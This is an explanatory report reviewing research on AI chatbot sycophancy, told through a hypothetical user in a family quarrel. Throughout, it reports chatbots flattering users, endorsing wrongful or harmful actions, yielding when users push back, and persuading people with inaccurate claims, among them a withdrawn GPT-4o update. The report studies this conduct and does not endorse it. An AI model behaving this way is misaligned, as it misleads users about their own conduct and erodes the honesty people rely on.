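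Companies can also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against written criteria. This removes the influence of the rater's pride, but the criteria may introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, with no mention of sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony criteria favoured replies that avoid correcting users' factual errors.

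The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with criteria that emphasised one of 20 such values and others with criteria that emphasised its opposite. On average, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second with 36.9%. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, about six percentage points. The effect is small, and the team had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how a company could end up with a slightly more sycophantic chatbot by training it for an appealing trait such as supportiveness.

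### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In spring 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user like Ruth would have had reason to worry about all of these behaviours.

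ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which measure things like whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users, and their relative weights affect the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's use of memory, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula above, this amounts to changing r(y), which raises the reward for an agreeable reply relative to a more accurate one. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

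OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, because they seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway on the strength of the other results. The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault, since it relied on the same sort of approval that the new signal rewarded. (Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model that users like.)

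By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation is valuable evidence because it concerns a real product that 500 million people were using each week, and because the company was admitting a mistake. But it does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

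### Training for warmth

A company can make a chatbot more sycophantic without asking anyone which reply they prefer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make them warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using raters or a preference model.

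Across four sets of questions, the warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 points on medical questions. When users also stated a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points. It also widened when users mentioned feeling sad, to an average of 11.9 points, even on questions where they had not suggested a wrong answer.

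Several checks support the conclusion that warmth was responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost some general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, sometimes had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

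A kind reply can still disagree, but the models came to link kindness with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that they picked this up from human writing, where people often soften or withhold an unwelcome truth to protect a relationship. The researchers' idea of a warm style also included validating language, along with empathy and informality, so an additional, simpler reason may be that the rewritten replies taught the models a little agreement directly.

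It is unclear how far the result applies to Ruth's question. Most of the tests had a correct answer, and the researchers report only early evidence that warm models also approve too readily when people ask for personal advice. Large companies may train for warmth more carefully than the researchers did, but smaller firms that build companion apps often use methods similar to the experiment's. The warm models did worst with users like Ruth, who are upset and have already formed an opinion.

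### How often chatbots approve of what users did

Social sycophancy is hard to measure because questions about things like family quarrels have no right answer to look up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that approve of what the user did or plans to do, counting only replies that clearly approve or disapprove. If a chatbot approved in 30 replies, disapproved in 20 and took no clear position in 50, its rate would be 60%.

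In their first study, the researchers measured this rate for 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used three sets of messages and had a language model sort the replies, after checking its judgements against people's.

| Messages | Number | Human approval | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
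| Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | no human figure | 47% |

The study's best-known finding is that the models approved of users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This could mean 49% more than the human rate of 39%, which would be about 58%, or 49 percentage points above it, which would be about 88%. The second reading is correct. The study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder gives these differences as 38 points for the lowest model and 55 for the highest. An average of 58% would be only 19 points above the human rate, lower than the lowest model. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did. (The article gives the average difference as 48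 in one place and 49 in another, which is why the table has "about 87%".)

The human answers to the general questions came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint with the same title. Both groups may be blunter than most people would be with a friend. An advice columnist can criticize a stranger without having to see her afterwards. The 39% is therefore a reasonable standard for public advice, but friends might approve more often.

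The rates for general advice and harmful actions also exclude the many replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions took a clear position. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful actions therefore means that roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements drew clear approval. That is still a lot for a set that includes forging a supervisor's signature, and it may understate the problem, because the researchers found that people often took a neutral reply as approval.

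The Reddit posts are the closest of the three to Ruth's situation. They come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts in which the majority of readers had voted against the poster. The human approval rate is therefore 0% by definition, although some readers may have sided with the poster. The models approved of the poster in about half of these cases.

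An approving reply may not look like flattery. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. One model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money.

The 51% figure doesn't measure how the models treat people who were in the right. A chatbot that approved of half the people in the wrong would still be distinguishing between the two groups, though poorly, if it approved of nearly everyone in the right. If it approved of only half of them too, it would be doing no better than chance. Reddit voters may also be wrong about a dispute, although the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements instead.

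### Sycophancy in real conversations

Anthropic's study of personal guidance, described earlier, measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude. An automated grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the conversations but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. The spirituality result is harder to interpret because people disagree about when a chatbot should challenge someone's faith.

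In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, even though it had only the user's account. It also helped some users interpret ordinary friendly behaviour as a sign of romantic interest, at their request.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user disputed what it said, compared with 9% of those where the user did not. If Ruth answered the questioning reply by saying that the chatbot obviously didn't know Tom, its next message might well be more agreeable. Anthropic thinks this happens because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, and because it has only the user's account.

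The comparison alone can't prove that pushback causes sycophancy, since people may push back more in conversations that are difficult for other reasons. But Sharma and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test, in which the researchers supplied the objection, makes it more likely that it does. Pushback probably explains little of the high rate for relationships, though. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If only pushback mattered, the sycophancy rate for relationships would be about 11%, but Anthropic found 25%. Something else about these conversations must matter more, and the user's one-sided account is an obvious candidate.

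Anthropic's 9% and Cheng and colleagues' 51% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Claude is much less sycophantic than other chatbots. Reddit users had voted that all the posters in Cheng and colleagues' sample were in the wrong, whereas many of the people who asked Claude for guidance were presumably in the right, or had a question with no side to take, such as whether to accept a job. Anthropic also counted every guidance conversation, including those in which Claude took no position. Both differences lower its figure. But Anthropic assessed whole conversations, which raises its figure because they give a chatbot more chances to be sycophantic than a single reply does. A reply that approves of a sensible decision counts towards Cheng and colleagues' action endorsement rate but isn't sycophantic by Anthropic's standard. Anthropic also used one Claude model to grade others,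 which might have made the grader lenient.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on the same 3,298 messages, which they had designed to invite undeserved agreement. The share of replies that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. This wide range suggests that companies' choices make a large difference and that training a chatbot does not have to make it sycophantic.

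Some Claude models scored close to zero on this test, far below Anthropic's 25% for relationships. The results may still be compatible, because each test was a single message, so the user had no chance to push back. The messages also covered facts and other topics on which a model may disagree more readily.

These rates are better evidence of how chatbots behaved up to early 2026 than of what Ruth would encounter at the end of that year. The most recent models in Meta's study, Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all have successors, and Anthropic reports that retraining roughly halved the relationship rate in a later Claude model.

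Meta's test also showed that the same model can become more sycophantic depending on what it has been told about the user. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but with only 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by about seven points. All 14 models became more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a profile of somebody else made little difference.

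The profiles were of invented people, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. But many chatbots now store details about their users and use those details in later conversations. If Ruth's chatbot has stored that she is the organised one in the family and that Tom has let her down before, she may get a more agreeable answer than a stranger who described the same quarrel.

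## What one affirming conversation does to a person's judgement

Suppose the chatbot sends Ruth the agreeing reply, and she spends 15 minutes discussing the quarrel with it before bed. How this affects Tom depends on what she does in the morning. Cheng and colleagues, who had measured how often chatbots approve of users' actions, also ran three experiments on how that approval affects people. Their 2,405 participants were English speakers in the United States, with an average age of 38.

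### Imagined quarrels and a real one

In two of the experiments, participants read one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined that they had written it. The posts described everyday disputes with people such as relatives or housemates. The researchers chose them because Reddit readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each participant then read one reply, either affirming or disapproving. The affirming reply was GPT-4o's own answer. The disapproving reply kept GPT-4o's style but followed the argument of a Reddit reader who had blamed the poster.

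Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated how right "their" behaviour had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make it better or changing their own behaviour.

In the third experiment, which is much closer to Ruth's situation, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Cheng and colleagues accepted only people who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. That ruled out about half of the 1,713 people they recruited. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions that made one version treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".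 The affirming version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

The table gives the difference between the affirming and disapproving groups on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
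| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the disapproving group's average, and the points are easier to interpret. In the live chat, people who had heard disapproval rated themselves at about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale, and those who had heard approval at about 5.2. Willingness to repair was about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval, so people in the affirming group were still, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends. The difference in willingness to repair is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.75 points.

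The effects were probably smaller in the live chat because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. They know the other person, and they may have talked the matter over with friends. The researchers also asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone. The live-chat figures are the better guide to what might happen to Ruth, although her quarrel is only two days old, so she may be easier to sway.

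Reddit readers had blamed the poster in all four imagined quarrels, so participants who came to feel more right were moving away from the majority's verdict. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some of those participants may have behaved perfectly well. If so, the disapproving chatbot was the one that misled them. The live chat shows that the chatbot's stance changed people's judgement, but not which group judged better.

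### Letters, and a wish to come back

Ratings of willingness are only a rough guide to behaviour, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person. In the disapproving group, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming group. Writing an apology takes more commitment than choosing a number, but the analysis was exploratory. The published methods mention such messages only for the imagined quarrels, where participants were apologising for something they had not done, to someone they would never meet. The researchers did not check whether anyone in the live chat later made peace with the other person.

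The affirming replies were also less likely than the disapproving ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain why the affirming replies made people less willing to apologise. A reply to Ruth could describe the deposit, the short notice and the unanswered messages accurately and still leave her no more curious about why Tom pulled out.

Participants preferred the chatbot that affirmed them. In the live chat, they rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality. They also trusted it more, both as a capable adviser (0.43 points) and as an honest one (0.45). They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher, or 13%. These differences are modest, but the chatbot they preferred also left people less willing to apologise.

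### Tone and source

Warm wording did not explain the effect on judgement. In the first experiment, half of the participants read replies in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and the other half read machine-like replies with the same content. The tone had no statistically significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it did not significantly change the effect of approval.

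Training a model to be warm can change its verdicts as well as its style, but Cheng and colleagues varied only the style and kept the verdict the same. If Ruth's chatbot tells her kindly that she was too harsh, the kindness probably won't stop her from accepting the criticism.

In the second experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more. But approval changed participants' judgement about as much whether they believed it came from a person or an AI.

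The experiments on empathy found that chatbot labels also make people feel less heard. In this experiment, people who felt less heard and trusted the adviser less were not less influenced by it. Each combination of reply and label had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small protective effect, but a large one is unlikely. Approval did have more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective.

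### Approval compared with disapproval

The main weakness of these experiments is that participants in the comparison group were told they were in the wrong, instead of talking to a balanced chatbot or to no chatbot at all. In the live chat, they were told this for up to eight rounds.

The difference between the affirming and disapproving groups is the amount by which approval raises a person's rating plus the amount by which disapproval lowers it. In the live chat, that sum was 1.04 points for belief in being right. Approval might account for all of it, half of it or almost none. Nobody can separate the two effects, because participants gave their ratings only after the conversation and we don't know what they would have answered without any advice.

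If a is large, Ruth's agreeing chatbot has made her more stubborn. If c accounts for most of the difference, the chatbot has left her about as stubborn as before, and the result mainly shows that criticism can make people think again. That would still matter to someone who had hoped for a challenging opinion, but as a missed benefit more than a harm.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. One would have been hard to provide, because people often took neutral replies as approval. If Ruth asks whether she was right and the chatbot responds with tips for getting Tom to answer her messages, she may reasonably take the reply as approval of what she said.

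### A neutral chatbot for comparison

Two of the same researchers later worked with a larger team on *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). This team did use a neutral chatbot, to isolate the effect of approval, since approval and challenge may have separate effects. The chatbot was meant to offer several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instructions about stance. Because language models tend to agree with users, a second pass then removed any remaining validating language.

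The team had found that people who used an affirming chatbot for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. The affirming chatbot may have given them a worse opinion of the people they had quarrelled with. The researchers tested this explanation in a separate preregistered study (one whose plan they had recorded in advance) with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

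This is the most direct evidence available on whether one affirming conversation would turn Ruth against Tom, and it suggests not, at least not more than a balanced one would. It does not contradict the earlier experiments, partly because the two teams measured different things. Ruth could become surer that she was right to speak up without blaming Tom more. She could also understand his position and still wait for him to apologise first.

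The study of 1,099 people makes a large effect on blame unlikely but leaves room for a small one. If participants were split evenly between two chatbots, the study had about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the live-chat effect sizes were roughly 0.6 for belief in being right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. If approval accounted for half of each, its effects would be about 0.3 and 0.13. The study would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.3 on blame but could easily have missed one of 0.13.

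Some people may also have taken the neutral chatbot's replies as mild approval, which would have shrunk the difference. The researchers checked that participants could tell the chatbots apart, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Other results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one affirming conversation does have some effect by itself. In a study of 391 people who discussed a personal situation, the affirming chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (effect size 0.39). In another study, of 592 people, those who had used the affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (effect size 0.26). If Ruth felt that way, she might not ring a friend who would have asked about Tom.

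In the three-week study, however, users of the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views after their conversations than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. We would expect this result if disapproval accounted for much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Together, the two teams' results show that a chatbot's approval or disapproval clearly affects how people judge their own conduct, and that people who hear approval are less inclined to make amends than people who hear criticism. Nobody has yet shown that a single affirming conversation makes people less inclined to make amends than a balanced conversation, or no conversation, would. The results therefore don't support the broader claim that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to apologise.

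### Political opinions and one-sided facts

The evidence that approval itself has an effect is better when the subject is politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with an affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people feel more certain about them, while short conversations with a disagreeable chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty.

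PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the comparison groups included people who talked to a chatbot with no special instructions and people who chatted about pets. A chat about pets shouldn't change anyone's view of gun laws or taxes, so it provides something close to the missing b. The results suggest that a and c are both greater than zero for political attitudes.

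Talking to the affirming chatbots also made participants more likely to think they were better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. This finding is less secure, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral chatbots over three weeks and found no significant increase in how favourably people rated themselves against the average person.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of validating the user and presenting facts that support the user's side, which an affirming chatbot usually does together. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while the validation increased their enjoyment. Cheng and colleagues' results on tone fit this pattern, as does their finding that affirming replies tended to leave out the other person. A chatbot could therefore make Ruth more certain of her view without ever complimenting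 her, by mentioning only the facts in her favour.

This might also help explain why approval had a clear effect on political attitudes but none on blame in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. A chatbot that agrees with a user about immigration can supply statistics and arguments the user had never heard. In a family quarrel, it has only the facts the user typed, so it can rearrange Ruth's case against Tom but can't add much to it. No experiment has tested this explanation.

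### An ordinary chatbot as the comparison

In the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated the user's thinking, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. Most people use a chatbot like the third, which nobody has instructed to take their side or to oppose them.

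People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and the effort people put into thinking.

An ordinary chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for a neutral one, which is presumably why Ibrahim and colleagues had to edit theirs. The result also makes experiments with deliberately affirming chatbots more relevant to everyday use. However, sycophancy varies so much between models that a different ordinary chatbot might have given a different result.

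As Lee points out, Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, and neither measure shows that anyone made a better decision. People who are challenged may also write more because they are defending themselves. If the chatbot told Ruth that she had humiliated her brother, she might send three paragraphs defending herself without reconsidering anything.

Confidence is easier to assess when a task has a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. An unmodified chatbot raised people's confidence in their guesses about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Finding a hidden rule is very different from judging a family quarrel, but the experiment is separate evidence that a chatbot can make people overconfident without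 special instructions.

### The exchange in *Science*

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about Cheng and colleagues' article, along with a reply from the researchers. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between a chatbot's approval and people's willingness to put things right. But Meng objects that the researchers judged the chatbots against Reddit comments and expert advice, which may not resemble what people hear in everyday life. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng writes, as quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026).

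Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right standard depends on the role people expect the chatbot to play, and that one user may want the same program to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had used the judgements of people with no stake in the dispute as their standard because many users see chatbots as neutral. They say it is an open question whether friends and relatives would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

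Meng's objection applies mainly to the claim that chatbots approve more often than people do. The experiments on judgement compared one reply with another, so they don't depend on how often Ruth's friends would take her side. But the objection affects how much the results matter in practice. If Ruth would otherwise have rung a friend who told her Tom had always been like that, the chatbot may have done no more damage than the friend. Cheng and colleagues' second experiment supports this, since approval had about the same influence when people thought it came from a person.

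Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, which could put people off. The experiments partly support this, since participants preferred the chatbots that approved of them. But Cheng and colleagues point out in their response that a warm style did not account for the effects on judgement. In the imagined quarrels, people who read a warm reply saying they were in the wrong were about as willing to make amends as people who read a cool one. A company could therefore keep the style that people like while making its chatbot less ready to tell them they are right.

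## How a chatbot moves people toward views that were not theirs

Suppose Ruth keeps writing to the chatbot about Tom for several weeks, and it keeps taking her side. Then it suggests that she stop organising family occasions and keep her distance from her brother for a while, which she had never considered. She might accept this without asking why, although she would have wanted a reason from a stranger.

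The fear behind this example is that agreement earns the user's trust, trust makes the user less critical, and a less critical user accepts suggestions they would otherwise reject. Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two were true.

Effects also tend to shrink along a chain like this. To use invented numbers, suppose agreement raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and each standard deviation of trust made people 0.3 standard deviations more willing to accept a suggestion. Agreement would then raise their willingness by 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 2,200 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small. The experiments on trust described below had between 100 and 407.

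A chatbot might also change Ruth's mind without any of this, by giving her reasons she finds convincing.

### Agreement earns trust if it seems sincere

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people trusted the affirming chatbot more than the disapproving one. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, instead compared chatbots that agreed with the user with chatbots that stayed balanced. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars for about six minutes with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Each chatbot outlined both sides and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then argued for the participant's view, and the other two kept giving pros and cons. One chatbot in each pair also praised the participant ("That's an excellent point!"), while the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

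| Chatbot | How authentic it seemed (1 to 7) | Participants whose opinion stayed the same or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, neutral tone | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Agreed, with praise | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Balanced, with praise | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Balanced, neutral tone | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreement made a chatbot with a neutral tone seem more authentic, but made one that praised the user seem less authentic. People who found a chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. One participant said the chatbot that both agreed and gave praise was like a "yes man". Another thought his neutral chatbot agreed with him because he was making good points.

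The evidence for the reversal is not very strong. Participants rated the praising chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), so it is surprising that praise made such a difference. The last column comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants' opinions of driverless cars did not change significantly overall. The pattern is still plausible, because a chatbot that calmly tells Ruth that Tom broke an agreement may earn more trust than one that tells her how wise she is.

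People can also lose trust in a chatbot when it agrees with something plainly wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, some participants used a chatbot that agreed with them even when they were factually wrong. They relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. Ruth is less protected in this way, because she can't look up whether Tom was selfish.

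### The weak link between trust and scrutiny

There is much less evidence that trust makes people less critical. Sun and Wang measured reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, by asking participants about irritation and whether they had looked for flaws in the replies. Reactance was lower with the agreeing chatbots (2.09 against 2.75), which suggests that people examine agreeable replies less closely. However, those replies repeated the participants' own opinions, and most people would look for fewer flaws in those anyway. Unlike Ruth's chatbot, the chatbots in the study never went on to suggest something the participants did not already believe.

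In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against experts. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, discussed it with a chatbot that gave prepared counterarguments, and then decided again. Some chatbots were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's work or hobbies.

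With every version of the chatbot, most people who had approved the budget changed their minds. Those who trusted the chatbot more were more persuaded and more likely to change their decision. But neither warmth nor tailoring had an effect through trust, and the most persuasive version was the neutral one that did not adapt to the participant. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the chatbot's competence less, yet followed it more.

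The researchers asked about trust only after the second decision, so some participants may have trusted the chatbot because it had convinced them, rather than the other way round. The participants also had no stake in the flood barrier and knew nothing about it beforehand, so they lost nothing by changing their minds.

People still pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This suggests that people do not accept whatever a chatbot tells them, although those participants had not spent weeks confiding in it.

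The step from trust to lower scrutiny has the weakest support of the three, because no published experiment appears to have used agreement to raise people's trust and then measured how carefully they examined a new suggestion.

### Facts do much of the persuading

Chatbots can change people's minds without agreeing with them first. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence, and GPT-4 then argued against it point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In this case, the persuasion made people's beliefs more accurate.

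Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes conversations with chatbots persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. After talking to leading models, participants rated their agreement roughly 9 to 12 points higher than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

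They then varied the models, their training and their instructions.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently | 3.50 |
| Selecting replies with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
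| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.43 |

The selection method scores replies as a preference model would, except that the scores predict how far a reply will change the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average.

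The chatbots made more factual claims in the more persuasive conditions. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners recommend, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, were less persuasive than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

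The extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to give facts and evidence. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

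A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on people's views remained. But the researchers doubt that many people would sit through such dense political discussions outside a study.

Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that a team led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle found smaller effects among nearly 3,700 Americans. Opinions on immigration and schools moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither conversation nor tailoring worked better than a single generic paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The results probably differ because Argyle's team checked that every version made the same core arguments, whereas a longer conversation normally leaves room for more claims. If the claims are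 what persuade people, presenting the same ones in a conversation should add little.

These results don't apply directly to Ruth, since a chatbot has no store of facts about Tom. But it could make general claims about how families fall out, or what psychologists advise when a relative keeps letting someone down. She might find these claims as persuasive as statistics about immigration and just as hard to check.

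Ruth's opinions and her actions may also respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can change both attitudes and behaviour, but that the two effects were uncorrelated. In one of its experiments, the chatbot versions that people felt they had learned more from also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not change behaviour more (−0.16). Instructions to give information about the issue were among the most effective for changing attitudes and the least effective for changing behaviour. A chatbot might therefore convince Ruth that distance is healthy without affecting whether she rings Tom.

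A chatbot that argues can also provoke resistance. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports an experiment in which 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed the easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views held them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. Agreeing first might avoid that reaction and make it easier to change people's views, but the experiment did not test this.

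### Following advice about one's own life

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied conversations much closer to Ruth's. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

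That figure is less striking next to the comparison group, where 59.5% said they had followed the advice they got about their hobbies. Many people will apparently try a suggestion that comes up in a pleasant conversation. The share who followed advice was 16 percentage points higher among those who discussed a personal problem.

People did not become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% followed the advice, the lowest share for any level of severity. Very few conversations involved very high stakes, though, so the study provides little evidence about decisions like leaving a marriage.

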